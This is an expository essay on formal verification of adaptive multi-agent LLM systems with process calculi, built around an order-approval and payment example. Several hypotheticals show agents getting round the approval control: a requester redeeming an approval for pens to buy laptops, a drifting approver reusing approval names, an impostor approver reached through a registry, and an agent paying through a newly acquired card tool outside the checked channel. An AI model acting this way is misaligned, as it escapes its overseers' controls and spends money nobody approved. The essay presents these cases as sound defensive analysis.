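# Process-algebra verification of multi-agent AI systems that adapt after deployment

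## Process calculi and the ways a deployed agent population changes

A process calculus, also called a process algebra, is a formal language for describing systems whose parts run at the same time and exchange messages. Each calculus has rules that determine what a described system can do next, and methods for proving that the system behaves as specified. Robin Milner developed the Calculus of Communicating Systems (CCS) between 1973 and 1980, and Tony Hoare published the first version of Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP) in 1978. The pi-calculus, which Milner, Joachim Parrow and David Walker published in 1992, extends CCS to systems whose connections change as they run.

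Process calculi seem well suited to verifying populations of AI agents. An agent here is a program in which a large language model picks the next action and carries it out through tools, such as a web search or a payment interface. Agents now exchange messages with other agents, some of them built by other companies, and they keep changing after release. These changes make verification difficult because a proof in a process calculus is about a written description, called a term, and applies to the running system only while the term still describes that system.

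For example, a company might use several AI agents to place orders and another to approve them. A payment service would instruct the bank to pay for an order only after the approver had approved it. The company wants to know that no order can be paid without approval, and to still be sure of this next month.

### Channels, actions and operators

A sequential program can be read as a function from the state of memory before it runs to the state afterwards. Sangiorgi (2012), in *An Introduction to Bisimulation and Coinduction*, uses two short programs to show why this reading fails when programs run side by side. `X := 2` and `X := 1; X := X + 1` compute the same function, since both leave 2 in X. If each runs alongside another program that also does `X := 2`, the first still always leaves 2 in X, but the second can leave 3, because the other program may write its 2 between the two assignments.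 Predicting what a component does alongside others therefore requires knowing when and how it interacts with them, which a process calculus records.

The pi-calculus has few operators. Its processes exchange names over channels, which are themselves names. Parrow, in *An Introduction to the π-Calculus*, suggests reading a name as an access right, so a process that holds the name of a printer's channel can print.

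```
c(x).P     wait for a name on channel c, call it x, then go on as P
c̅⟨y⟩.P     send the name y on channel c, then go on as P
τ.P        take one internal step, invisible from outside, then go on as P
0          do nothing more
P + Q      go on as P or as Q; the first step of one discards the other
P | Q      run P and Q side by side; they may also talk to each other
(νk)P      make a new name k, known at first only inside P  (restriction)
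!P         as many copies of P as anyone needs, side by side  (replication)
```

Authors usually drop a final `.0`, and write `k()` and `k̅` for receiving and sending a bare signal that carries no name.

In CCS, a communication joins exactly one sender with one receiver, whereas in CSP, any number of components perform an event together if the parallel operator between them lists that event. *Encoding CSP into CCS* (Hatzel, Wagner and colleagues, 2015) describes this difference. The pi-calculus keeps the two-party communication of CCS and lets processes send channel names as messages, so a process can gain links it did not have at the start.

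Restriction, which makes a name private, works differently when processes can send names to each other. In CCS they can't, so a private channel always stays with the processes in its original scope. In the pi-calculus, a process can send a private name to a process outside the name's scope, which then expands to include the recipient. This is called scope extrusion. Parrow illustrates it with a server S that controls a printer R. In the term `(νe)(S | e().R)`, R cannot start until it receives a signal on the private name `e`. At first, only the server can send that signal. If the server sends `e` to a client, that client can also start the printer, but no one else can. Approvals in the purchasing example work the same way.

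The example also needs messages with two parts, a reply channel and an order. If agents send these parts one after the other on a shared channel, parts from different agents can get mixed up. Suppose two purchasing agents each send a reply channel and then an order while two copies of the approver are listening. Each copy may receive one agent's reply channel and the other agent's order, and so send the approval to the wrong agent. Mennicke (2023), in *Concurrency Theory*, gives both this naive encoding and a safe one, which Parrow also uses. In the safe encoding, the sender creates a private channel, sends it over the shared channel, and then sends the two parts over the private channel. The notation `ask(x,o)` abbreviates the safe encoding.

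### From a term to a graph

A labelled transition system consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a set of transitions, each taking one state to another by an action. It can be drawn as a graph in which each arrow is labelled with an action. In a process calculus, the states are the terms of the calculus, and a few rules determine the transitions.

Mennicke's rules are roughly as follows. The term `c̅⟨y⟩.P` has one arrow, which is labelled with the sending of y on c and leads to P. The term `c(x).Q` has an arrow for every name it might receive, and the arrow for y leads to Q with y in place of x. A choice has the arrows of both its branches. In `P | Q`, either side can move alone, and where one side can send what the other can receive, there is also an arrow labelled τ along which both move together. Replication `!P` can do whatever P can do, and `!P` remains available afterwards.

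Restriction removes the transitions in which P sends or receives on `k`, because nothing outside `(νk)P` can use that channel. Scope extrusion works because `(νk)P` can still send the name `k` itself over another channel if P can, under a special label. When a receiver takes the name, a further rule puts sender and receiver together inside a single `(νk)`.

Building this graph by hand is tedious, and unnecessary for simple cases. Mennicke states the Harmony Lemma, by which the τ arrows agree with the steps produced by letting matching sends and receives react directly, up to trivial rewriting such as reordering parallel parts or renaming private names. A reader can therefore follow a purchase on paper by crossing off one matching send and receive at each step.

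### Why equal traces are not enough

Engineers often want to compare two processes, such as a specification and an implementation, or an old agent and its replacement. The obvious way is to compare their traces. In *Topics in Concurrency*, Winskel (2019) defines a trace as a sequence of actions that a process can perform, and calls two processes trace equivalent if they have the same set of traces.

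The processes `a.(b + c)` and `a.b + a.c` are trace equivalent because both have the same traces, namely the empty trace, `a`, `a` then `b`, and `a` then `c`. But after `a`, the process `a.(b + c)` can still do either `b` or `c`, while `a.b + a.c` can do only one of them, depending on which branch it took.

The difference matters in practice if `a` is inserting a coin, `b` is pressing the tea button and `c` is pressing the coffee button. Suppose each vending machine is combined with a customer who inserts a coin, presses the tea button and then goes to work. The customer can get to work with either machine, so even the combined systems have equal traces. But `a.b + a.c` may commit to coffee when the coin is inserted, and the customer, who will only press the tea button, is then stuck forever. Message logs are traces, so logs alone cannot distinguish the two machines. A log that stops after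 the coin looks the same whether the customer is stuck or just slow.

Bisimilarity is the stricter comparison. In Sangiorgi's definition, two processes are bisimilar if some bisimulation pairs them. A bisimulation is a relation between processes that meets two conditions whenever it pairs P with Q. First, if P can take a step with some action μ to a process P′, then Q can take a step with the same μ to some Q′ such that the relation pairs P′ with Q′. Second, the same holds with the roles of P and Q exchanged.

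The two machines, `a.(b + c)` and `a.b + a.c`, are not bisimilar. The process `a.b + a.c` can do `a` and become `b`, and `a.(b + c)` can match this step only by doing `a` and becoming `b + c`. A bisimulation that paired the two machines would therefore also have to pair `b + c` with `b`, which is impossible because `b + c` can do `c` and `b` cannot.

The definition of bisimilarity needs no base case, which suits agents meant to run indefinitely. To prove two processes bisimilar, one writes down a relation that contains them as a pair and checks that every pair in it meets the definition's conditions. Deciding bisimilarity takes polynomial time on finite graphs, whereas deciding trace equivalence is PSPACE-complete, so its worst cases are out of reach in practice.

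Nearly every step in the purchasing system is internal, so the useful form is weak bisimilarity, which lets a process match a step with the same visible action and any number of τ steps before and after it. Even weak bisimilarity can be too strict for a decentralised system. Hatzel and colleagues translated the many-party events of CSP into two-party messages, and found that the translation needed to send names. It was weakly bisimilar to the original when a central coordinator arranged the events, but satisfied only coupled similarity, a slightly weaker relation, when the coordination was spread over the processes.

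Weak bisimilarity can fail when scattered parties settle a choice in stages. Suppose the specification picks one of three suppliers in a single step. A decentralised implementation may first rule out one supplier and decide between the remaining two later. No state of the specification corresponds to that halfway point, so weak bisimilarity fails, even though the implementation never picks a supplier that the specification does not allow. Whether this failure matters depends on what the company cares about, but a proof method that requires weak bisimilarity will reject some good decentralised designs.

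### Safety, liveness and model checking

An engineer may want to check a single requirement instead of comparing whole systems. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the standard account of the kinds of requirement. It defines an execution as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeated forever if the program stops, and a property as a set of executions. A program has the property if all its executions belong to the set.

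A safety property rules out something bad. "No order gets paid without approval" is one. What makes it a safety property is that a violation happens at an identifiable point and nothing afterwards can undo it. A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, as in "every request gets an answer". Here no finite stretch of execution is ever beyond repair, because the answer might still come. In symbols, with σ an execution outside or inside the property P, σᵢ its first i states, α any finite beginning and β any infinite continuation:

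```
safety:     if σ ∉ P, then there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every β
liveness:   for every α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P
```

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the order stays unpaid until the approver approves it, and approval does come" combines the safety property that the order is never paid before approval with the liveness property that approval eventually comes. The split is useful because the two parts need different kinds of proof. A safety proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. To prove liveness, one finds a quantity that keeps decreasing until the required event must happen.

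A deadlock is a reachable state in which no component can take another step although some still have work to do. The customer facing the machine that offers only coffee is in a deadlock. Alpern and Schneider count freedom from deadlock among the safety properties, although some people think of it as a matter of progress. It is a safety property because the deadlock itself is the bad thing, and it happens at a definite moment.

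Some requirements fall outside the scheme. "It is always possible to restart the system" is about what could happen from each state, so no single execution can show it to be true or false. *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009) gives this as an example of a requirement that is easy to express in a branching-time logic, which can describe alternative futures, but impossible to express in a logic of single executions.

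Model checking tests such requirements automatically. Given a finite graph, a starting state and a formula, a program searches the graph and reports whether the formula holds. If it does not, most model checkers print a counterexample, an execution that leads to the violation. Clarke and colleagues remark that some people use model checking for this feature alone. Companies have used the method on circuits, communication protocols and device drivers. For the branching-time logic CTL, the search takes time proportional to the size of the graph multiplied by the length of the formula, but the graph can be very large, since a system of n processes with m states each can have mⁿ states. Clarke and colleagues estimate that plain enumeration can handle around a million states. Compressed representations of the graph can handle many more for some systems, but no technique removes the problem in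 the worst case unless a widely held conjecture of complexity theory is false.

### The purchasing agents as a term

The purchasing system has an approver A, a payment service S, a bank B and any number of requesters, each with its own order o.

```
A = !ask(x,o).(νk)( x̅⟨k⟩ | r̅e̅g̅⟨k,o⟩ )
S = !reg(k,o).k().p̅a̅y̅⟨o⟩
B = !pay(o).0
R = (νx)( a̅s̅k̅⟨x,o⟩ | x(k).k̅ )

System = (ν reg, pay)( A | S | B ) | R1 | ... | Rn
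```

The line for A means that each time someone asks, the approver receives a reply channel x and an order o on the channel `ask`. It then creates a new name k, which serves as the approval. In parallel, it sends k to the requester along x and registers k together with o at the payment service on the channel `reg`.

For each registration, the payment service receives an approval channel k and an order o. It waits for a signal on k, then passes the order to the bank on `pay`. It listens on k only once per registration, so a requester that signals twice still gets one payment.

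The bank accepts every order that arrives on `pay`. What it does with the money lies outside the model.

A requester makes a private reply channel x, sends it to the approver with the order, and meanwhile waits on x. It then signals on whatever name it receives there. The requesters R1 to Rn differ only in their orders, o1 to on.

In the last line, `(ν reg, pay)` keeps those two channels private to the approver, the service and the bank, while `ask` is open to anyone. None of the three ever sends `reg` or `pay` as a message, so a requester cannot obtain them, and proofs about the system depend on this.

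As it stands this approver approves everything. An approver that may also refuse needs a choice after the request:

```
A = !ask(x,o).( τ.(νk)( x̅⟨k⟩ | r̅e̅g̅⟨k,o⟩ ) + τ.0 )
```

The τ in front of each branch means that the approver decides by itself. The term does not include any grounds for the decision, such as price, budget or a language model's judgement, and it allows either outcome for every order.

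Here is one purchase by R1 with the approver that always approves. The requester's placeholder is now y, to distinguish it from the k that the approver creates.

```
        (ν reg,pay)( A | S | B ) | (νx)( a̅s̅k̅⟨x,o1⟩ | x(y).y̅ )
 ask →  (νx)( (ν reg,pay)( A | S | B | (νk)( x̅⟨k⟩ | r̅e̅g̅⟨k,o1⟩ ) ) | x(y).y̅ )
 x   →  (νk)( (ν reg,pay)( A | S | B | r̅e̅g̅⟨k,o1⟩ ) | k̅ )
 reg →  (νk)( (ν reg,pay)( A | S | B | k().p̅a̅y̅⟨o1⟩ ) | k̅ )
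 k   →  (ν reg,pay)( A | S | B | p̅a̅y̅⟨o1⟩ )
 pay →  (ν reg,pay)( A | S | B )
```

The requester sends its private channel `x` to the approver over `ask`, and the scope of `(νx)` widens to include the approver. The approver then sends the approval `k` back over `x`, and the scope of `k` widens to include the requester. From then on, the requester and the payment service share a channel that did not exist when the run began. After the registration, the signal on `k` releases the order, and the bank receives it. An outside observer would see only five τ steps.

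The steps on `x` and `reg` can happen in either order, so a single purchase has seven possible states, counting the start. Purchases do not interfere with each other, so n of them give 7ⁿ states. Eight requesters give 5,764,801 states, more than the million or so that plain enumeration handles, and ten give 282,475,249. If the requesters are interchangeable, recording how many are at each stage is enough, and ten requesters then need only 8,008 states. Clarke and colleagues describe such savings from symmetry as often exponential. The savings depend on the agents being alike, which is a strong assumption for agents that learn separately.

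After a refusal, the requester waits on x forever, so both "every order eventually gets paid" and the weaker property "every requester eventually gets an answer" are false. Calling the requester deadlocked requires care, because the approver, the service and the bank also wait forever after the last purchase, as servers should. The graph does not distinguish the two kinds of waiting, so someone has to specify for the model checker which is acceptable.

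### Connections, membership, behaviour and surroundings

A deployed agent population can stop matching the process-algebra term that models it in at least four ways. Agents can join or leave, and the connections between agents, an agent's behavior, or the environment can change.

The pi-calculus was designed to model systems whose connections change. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) compares nine open-source protocols, as they stood in mid-2025, that connect language-model agents to each other or to tools. In A2A, a protocol from Google, an agent describes itself in a small file called an Agent Card. It can host the card at a standard location on its own web domain, share it privately, or list it in a registry that other agents search. Four of the nine protocols relied on some kind of central registry, and four relied on addresses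 that the agent must know beforehand. Only LMOS had real peer-to-peer discovery, so on this evidence fully decentralised agent populations were still mostly a plan. The comparison covers what the protocols permit, not how often deployed agents use those features.

A requester that looks up its approver in a registry is easy to write down:

```
R = find(a).(νx)( a̅⟨x,o⟩ | x(k).k̅ )
```

The requester receives an address a on the channel `find` and then sends its request there. With this added step, the term no longer guarantees who gets the request, because nothing in it limits which address arrives. If the registry returns an impostor's address, the request goes to the impostor. Sander and colleagues also found policy enforcement largely missing from all nine protocols, so the agents and services themselves must enforce a rule like "no payment without approval".

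Membership changes when agents join or leave. Replication handles joining, since `!join(o).R` starts one more requester each time it receives an order on `join`. The term then no longer fixes n, so the graph has no upper limit on its size. Leaving is more awkward because the calculus has no operator that removes an agent from outside. The designer has to write departures into the agent, for instance as `x(k).(k̅ + τ.0)`, a requester that may receive its approval and then vanish. If it vanishes, the payment service is left listening on k for a signal that will never come. The rule about unapproved payments still holds, but the approved order stays open indefinitely, and each such departure adds another listener.

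Behaviour is the most varied of the four, because an agent built on a language model has several parts that can change separately.

An agent's memory can change. During a conversation, the model works with a record of recent messages and tool calls. Much of that record disappears afterwards, but some systems keep more. The LangChain Agent Protocol, one of the nine in the comparison, gives agents a long-term store that they can read and write across conversations. An approver with such a store might note that a requester's last twenty orders had no problems and check the next one less closely.

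An agent's prompt, the text its model reads before acting, can change. Sander and colleagues note that even minor variations in a prompt can produce entirely different outputs. In Agora, a protocol from researchers at Oxford, agents start by communicating in ordinary language. They can then negotiate a Protocol Document, a plain-text description of how they will communicate from then on. The agent's model and program stay the same, but it sends different messages because it has read a different text. Agora's agents also renegotiate their message format as they go, which is hard to represent in the calculus because each channel carries a fixed number of names per message.

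An agent can acquire a new tool after deployment by having the tool's description added to its prompt. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes this routine, because the agent needs only a server's address beforehand and discovers at run time what the server can do. If such a server began to offer a tool that pays suppliers by card, a purchasing agent connected to it could make payments without going through `pay`. The restriction `(ν reg, pay)` would still be in force but would no longer protect the company's money.

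A deployed agent's code can change. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system that Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues described in 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own source code. It tests each edited version on programming tasks and archives the working ones, from which it makes further versions. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, rose from 20% to 50%, while its underlying language model stayed the same.

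An agent's weights, the numbers in its language model that are set during training, can change. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model write its own training examples from new material, then trained it on them so that its weights stored the new knowledge. Performance on earlier material declined as the updates accumulated. Because updates aimed at one behaviour also affected others, re-checking only the behaviour that was meant to change could miss problems. This was a laboratory system, so it shows that such changes are possible, not that they are common among deployed agents.

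The environment can change while the agents stay the same. In the model, the bank accepts every order, but the real bank might start to reject payments above a limit or ask for a second confirmation that no agent can give. Orders that used to go through would then get stuck, though inspecting the agents would show no change. Prices, regulations and the web pages that agents read are also part of the environment. Whether a change counts as environmental or behavioural depends on what the modeller includes in the agent. When a provider replaces the AI model behind a paid interface, the company using it sees a change in its supplier, while someone modelling the whole population would say that an agent has new weights.

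### Changes the designer listed and changes the agent learned

Whether someone specified a change in advance matters greatly for a proof. The comparison of nine protocols by Sander and colleagues illustrates this distinction for message formats. Two of the protocols fix a single format, five let the parties choose among several predefined formats, and two, Agora and ANP, let agents work out new formats at run time.

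A listed change is part of the term. Take an approver with a normal mode M1 and a strict mode M2:

```
M1 = ask(x,o).( P1 | M1 ) + strict().M2
```

The agent handles requests according to P1 until a signal arrives on `strict`, and behaves as M2 from then on. The graph contains the states of M2 from the beginning, so a model checker visits them before deployment. Some calculi also have operators for replacing part of a running process. In all these cases, the proof already covers the way the system adapts.

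A learned change may lead to a state outside the graph. Suppose the approver, which now has a memory, learns to save effort by reusing one approval name for a requester it knows well. It registers k with order o1 and later registers the same k with order o2. The payment service is then listening on k twice, once for each order, so when the requester signals to pay for o1, the service may pay for o2 instead. The original term has no such state because `(νk)` creates a new name for every request. A proof about the original term remains correct but does not cover this approver.

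Many learned changes are less troublesome because the term already allows them. The approver that may refuse has one branch for approval and one for refusal, with no reasons attached to either. After it is retrained, its prompt is rewritten or its memory fills, every step it takes is still an arrow in the old graph, as long as it responds to each request with either a fresh approval that it registers or nothing. But the term does not specify which decisions are good, so an approver that has drifted into approving every order, however wasteful, still follows it exactly.

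## Proofs that survive the replacement of an agent

If a company replaces one of its purchasing agents, a proof made by searching the graph of the whole system has to be redone, because the graph included the old agent. A compositional proof combines separate proofs about the parts, so most of those can be kept. How much has to be redone depends on whether the proof assumed a particular behaviour from the old agent, assumed only that it kept a written contract, or assumed nothing about it.

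### Equivalent agents

If a bisimilar agent Q replaces an agent P that runs beside the rest of the system, R, then `P | R` and `Q | R` are bisimilar. To prove this, we define a relation that pairs the two systems and check each kind of step. If P moves alone, Q can match the step. If R moves alone, it can make the same move beside Q. If P and R exchange a message, Q matches P's half of the exchange and R's half stays the same. In the pi-calculus, the message may carry a private name, so the relation must also contain these pairs with restrictions around them.

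A congruence is an equivalence that survives every operator of the calculus in this way. Bisimilarity in the pi-calculus comes close. Bengtson and Parrow (2008), in *Formalising the pi-calculus using nominal logic*, used the proof assistant Isabelle to check that it survives every operator except input prefix, the operator that waits for a name. Two small processes show the problem with input:

```
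P = a̅ | b()
Q = a̅.b() + b().a̅
```

The processes P = `a̅ | b()` and Q = `a̅.b() + b().a̅` both send a signal on a and receive one on b, in either order, and they are bisimilar as long as a and b are different names. In `find(a).P` and `find(a).Q`, an input supplies the value of a, and the registry may return the address b. P then becomes `b̅ | b()`, whose two halves can communicate in a τ step. Q becomes `b̅.b() + b().b̅`, which has no such step, so the two are no longer bisimilar. *Proof Search Specifications of Bisimulation and Modal Logics for the pi-Calculus* (2008) attributes this failure partly to the definition of bisimilarity, which does not distinguish names that a later input may replace from names that stay fixed.

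The exception matters more for templates than for running agents. A running requester is in parallel with the other agents, so a bisimilar one can replace it. But in `!join(o).R`, which starts a new requester for each order, R comes after an input. Replacing R there requires a stricter comparison, such as bisimilarity under every substitution of names, which Bengtson and Parrow proved to be a congruence. *A Bisimilarity Congruence for the Applied pi-Calculus* (2018) proves the same for quasi-open bisimilarity, and shows that no strong bisimilarity can allow more replacements and still be a congruence.

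Weak bisimilarity, which ignores internal steps, is also not preserved by choice. The processes `quote()` and `τ.quote()` are weakly bisimilar, but in `τ.quote() + cancel()` the internal step can remove the option to cancel before anyone uses it, while `quote() + cancel()` has no such step.

With these exceptions, a company that replaces an agent only has to show that the new agent is bisimilar to the old one. Every proof about the whole system then still holds, provided it concerns a property that bisimilar systems share. But this check needs a process-algebra term for the new agent, and it will often fail because people usually update an agent to change what it does.

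### Refinement

The approver that always approves and the approver that may refuse are not even weakly bisimilar, since only one of them can reach a state in which the requester will never get an approval. Yet both satisfy the rule about unapproved payments. Refinement allows such replacements because it is a one-way comparison, requiring only that the old agent could have done whatever the new one does.

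Simulation is the usual way to prove refinement. Ishibashi and Ogata (2026), in *Combining model checking with simulation-based techniques for protocol verification*, define a simulation between a detailed machine and a more abstract one. Every initial state of the detailed machine must have a related initial state in the abstract machine. Whenever the detailed machine takes a step, the abstract machine must be able to reach a related state in zero or more steps. They prove that an invariant of the abstract machine then carries over to the detailed one, provided that whenever the invariant holds in an abstract state, the matching statement holds in every related detailed state.

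Ishibashi and Ogata studied two communication protocols whose state graphs become too large to search as channel capacities or window sizes grow. They model-checked a much simpler protocol instead, and connected it to the other two by a chain of simulations. A person still has to build the abstract model and guess the simulation relation.

Comparing single agents rather than whole systems also requires matching their visible actions. Each of the two approvers then refines the other. The approver that may refuse can match an approval by choosing to approve, and the approver that always approves has nothing to match after a refusal, because the approver that refused has stopped. But refinement does not preserve liveness. The process `!ask(x,o).0`, which accepts every request and never answers, also refines both approvers, and with it in place the bank would never pay for anything.

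### Contracts

An assume-guarantee proof does not compare the new agent with the old one. It relies on a contract, a formal statement of what an agent may do at its interface, and has two premises:

```
A meets the contract C
B, beside anything that meets C, satisfies φ
--------------------------------------------
A | B satisfies φ
```

*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves a version of this rule for communicating programs, in which an agent meets a contract if every trace of the agent is also a trace of the contract. Suppose `A | B` had a trace that violated φ. A's part of that trace would also be a trace of the contract C, so `C | B` could violate φ in the same way, which contradicts the second premise.

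The paper also proves that the rule is complete, meaning that whenever `A | B` satisfies φ, the rule can prove it using some contract. The proof takes A itself as the contract, so completeness doesn't guarantee a contract simpler than the agent. For an agent built on a language model, only a much simpler contract would be useful.

The purchasing example has one. Let φ be the rule that the bank pays for no order without approval, and let the approver's contract have two clauses:

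- The approver sends an order on `reg` only after approving it, and only once per approval.
- The approver never sends the names `reg` or `pay` in a message.

The contract doesn't specify why the approver approves an order, so after someone retrains the approver, the company only has to recheck the contract's two clauses, not the payment service. If the company replaces the payment service instead, it has to recheck the second premise but not the approver. Changing the contract takes more work, because the company must revisit every proof that relied on the old wording. A later section covers checking the clauses on a live agent.

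### Agents that rely on each other

Two agents may each keep their contract only if the other does. Concluding from this that both will keep their contracts is circular. In *Conjoining Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport (1995) use two small processes to show when this circular argument is valid. One process repeatedly sets c to the value of d, and the other repeatedly sets d to the value of c. Both variables start at 0.

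In one example, two processes satisfy the conditions that c always equals 0 provided d always does, and that d always equals 0 provided c always does. Both variables stay at 0. The same processes also satisfy the conditions that c eventually equals 1 provided d eventually does, and that d eventually equals 1 provided c eventually does, but neither variable ever becomes 1.

Agents can get stuck in the same way. Suppose a buyer places an order once it receives a budget, and a finance agent releases the budget once it receives the order:

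```
Buyer   = budget().o̅r̅d̅e̅r̅
Finance = order().b̅u̅d̅g̅e̅t̅
```

The buyer will eventually order if the finance agent eventually releases the budget, and the finance agent will eventually release the budget if the buyer eventually orders. Both statements are true, but `Buyer | Finance` is deadlocked from the start.

Circular reasoning can work for safety because a safety violation happens at a definite moment. Suppose each agent promises not to reveal a confidential price as long as the other has not revealed it. If the price ever came out, either one agent revealed it first or both revealed it at the same moment. In both cases, at least one agent broke its promise, because the other had not revealed the price before then. This argument fails for a liveness promise, such as a promise to eventually place an order, because failing to place an order happens at no particular moment and so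 there is no first violation.

The wording of an agent's contract matters even for safety. Suppose each agent's contract is only "if the other agent never reveals the price, this one never does". If the buyer reveals the price on Monday and the finance agent reveals it on Tuesday, both contracts are true, because the condition of each is false. Abadi and Lamport therefore require a stronger contract, in which an agent's guarantee must hold for at least one step longer than its assumption about the others. The buyer's leak on Monday then breaks its contract, whatever the finance agent does on Tuesday.

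Circular proofs of liveness are possible if the assumptions are ordered. In *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness*, McMillan (1999) gives a rule in which the proof that one property holds at time t may assume the other only up to time t − 1. He used it on a processor design that runs instructions out of order. An instruction can finish only if its inputs arrive, which requires other instructions to finish. The instructions that produce those inputs always enter the processor earlier, so the chain of waiting ends. The proof covered any number of registers and execution units and took 3.2 seconds of computing time.

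A population of agents could use the same method if each agent waited only for answers to requests older than its own. Agents that choose freely whom to ask have no such order of waiting unless someone imposes it.

### Requesters that may do anything

A company might have no contract with the requesters. The requesters could belong to other firms or learn things nobody foresaw. Researchers who verify security protocols face a similar problem with attackers, and they handle it by proving that a property holds in every possible environment.

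Gordon and Pucella's *Validating a Web Service Security Abstraction by Typing* defines safety using pairs of marked events. A begin-event records that one party intends to do something, such as send a particular message, and an end-event records that another party has accepted it. A process is safe if, in every run, each end-event has its own earlier begin-event with the same label. It is robustly safe if it remains safe when run alongside any opponent, meaning any process that cannot itself perform the marked events.

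In one of Gordon and Pucella's examples, Alice sends Bob a message encrypted with a key that only they share. An opponent cannot obtain the key, but it can copy the encrypted message and deliver it again, and Bob may then accept the same message twice. Their protocol for calling web services prevents this with a nonce, a fresh value that the server issues for each call and checks when the call arrives. They prove the protocol robustly safe, so an opponent that intercepts, replays or alters messages cannot make either side accept a false or repeated one.

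In the purchasing system, an approval can be the begin-event and a payment the end-event, with the order as the label. Robust safety then means that every payment for an order has its own earlier approval of that order, no matter which processes replace the requesters.

### The proof for the purchasing system

Let E be any process at all, standing for every requester and anything else outside the trusted part. The trusted part is the same as before, with the approver that may refuse:

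```
(ν reg, pay)( A | S | B ) | E

A = !ask(x,o).( τ.(νk)( x̅⟨k⟩ | r̅e̅g̅⟨k,o⟩ ) + τ.0 )
S = !reg(k,o).k().p̅a̅y̅⟨o⟩
B = !pay(o).0
```

The proof first shows that E never obtains the names `reg` and `pay`. The restriction initially keeps both names from E, which can obtain them only by receiving them in a message. The approver sends out k, which is new, and passes on the order o. The payment service passes on o, and the bank sends nothing. The reply channel x and the order o come from outside the trusted part, so as long as E has neither name, x and o cannot be `reg` or `pay`. No message can therefore be the first to disclose either name, and the claim follows by induction on the number of steps.

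It follows that only the approver can send on `reg`, only the payment service can send on `pay`, and nobody outside can intercept what they send. The rest of the proof is bookkeeping. For each order o, count the approvals so far, and count where each approved purchase now stands:

```
approved(o) = registering(o) + waiting(o) + due(o) + paid(o)
```

Here `registering(o)` counts registrations still on their way to the payment service, `waiting(o)` counts those for which the service is waiting for a signal on k, and `due(o)` counts payments on their way to the bank. At the start every count is 0. Four kinds of step change the counts:

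| Step | Effect |
|---|---|
| The approver approves o | `approved` and `registering` each rise by 1 |
| The service receives the registration | `registering` falls by 1, `waiting` rises by 1 |
| Someone signals on k | `waiting` falls by 1, `due` rises by 1 |
| The bank receives the payment | `due` falls by 1, `paid` rises by 1 |

Every step preserves the equation, so it is an invariant. No count can be negative, so `paid(o) ≤ approved(o)` always holds. The bank therefore pays only for approved orders, and at most once per approval.

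An agent in E might ignore the agreed format for two-part messages on `ask`. It could then confuse its own request or another requester's, but the approver would still decide on a definite order and register that same order.

The proof does not refer to the number of requesters, their connections or their behaviour, so it does not have to be redone when any of these change. It holds whether or not a language-model agent can be written as a pi-calculus term, because it assumes only that the agent cannot use a channel whose name it never received. If a registry sends a requester to an impostor, the impostor can issue a false approval, but the payment service has no registration for it and will not pay.

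The proof does not guarantee everything a company might expect. A requester can pass k to another agent, and whoever holds k can release the payment. The proof also does not depend on k being new each time. The approver with a memory, which reuses one k for two orders, still satisfies the inequality because it approved both, but a signal may release the wrong one.

The proof also does not establish liveness. Because `ask` is open to everyone, a process `!ask(x,o).0` in E can take other agents' requests and leave them unanswered. No proof that covers every environment can show that a request will be answered if it is sent on a channel where others may listen.

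### Asking for pens and buying laptops

A small change to the design breaks the guarantee. Suppose the approver still sees the order, but registers only the approval, and the requester names the order when it uses the approval:

```
A = !ask(x,o).( τ.(νk)( x̅⟨k⟩ | r̅e̅g̅⟨k⟩ ) + τ.0 )
S = !reg(k).k(o).p̅a̅y̅⟨o⟩
```

A requester that names the same order both times causes no trouble. If the model contained only requesters of this kind, a model checker would report no violation. But E may contain this one:

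```
(νx)( a̅s̅k̅⟨x,pens⟩ | x(k).k̅⟨laptops⟩ )
```

The approver approves pens, the requester receives the channel k and sends `laptops` on it, and the bank pays for laptops. The total number of payments still cannot exceed the total number of approvals, but for laptops alone, `paid` is 1 and `approved` is 0.

The trusted part is the same in both cases, and only the requester has changed. An agent need not be malicious to behave like this. It might have learned that requests for pens always succeed, or it might have changed its plan after the approval. A proof that assumes the original requesters would therefore be correct at release but could stop applying after the first update. In the original design, the service takes the order from the approver's registration, so the requester cannot change it.

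### What has to stay fixed

The proof assumes that the approver, the payment service and the bank's interface do not adapt. That seems to exclude an approver built on a language model, but the company can separate the model's decision from the code that acts on it:

```
A = !ask(x,o).(νy,n)( d̅e̅c̅i̅d̅e̅⟨o,y,n⟩
      | ( y().(νk)( x̅⟨k⟩ | r̅e̅g̅⟨k,o⟩ ) + n().0 ) )
```

Ordinary code now receives the request and sends the model the order and two new names, y for yes and n for no, over a private channel `decide`. The code registers the order only if a signal arrives on y. The model never receives `reg` or `pay`, so the company can retrain it or rewrite its prompt without redoing the proof. The guarantee is limited, because "approved" now means only that the code received a signal on y. The model might approve every order, or pass y to a requester that then approves its own order.

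The other main assumption is that the model includes every channel through which money can leave. The proof does not cover payments made through a card-payment tool outside the model. A later section discusses this gap, along with agents that split a large order into small ones.

The private channels also have to be private in practice. On a network, that usually means encryption, but even unbreakable encryption is not enough. *Dynamic Logic with Parallel Operator for Verifying Communication Protocols* (Fernandez and Benevides, 2026) gives an example in which an intruder can intercept and send messages but can decrypt only with keys it holds. Alice encrypts a message with Bob's public key. The intruder intercepts the message, cannot read it, and forwards it to Bob under its own name. Bob's program always replies by encrypting the same message for the apparent sender, so the intruder can read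 the reply. A real `reg` channel with this flaw would not behave like the private name in the proof.

### When small breach probabilities add up

Testing a language-model agent can show that it rarely breaks a rule, but not that it never does. Suppose a system is safe only if every agent keeps a certain rule, and each agent breaks it with probability 10⁻⁶ per step, independently of the others. For n agents taking t steps each, the chance of at least one breach is

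```
1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿᵗ
```

| Agents | Steps each | Chance of at least one breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 99.995% |

Reducing the 63% to 1% would require a breach probability of about 10⁻⁸ per step. To establish that figure by testing with 95% confidence, the company would need about 300 million independent test steps without a breach.

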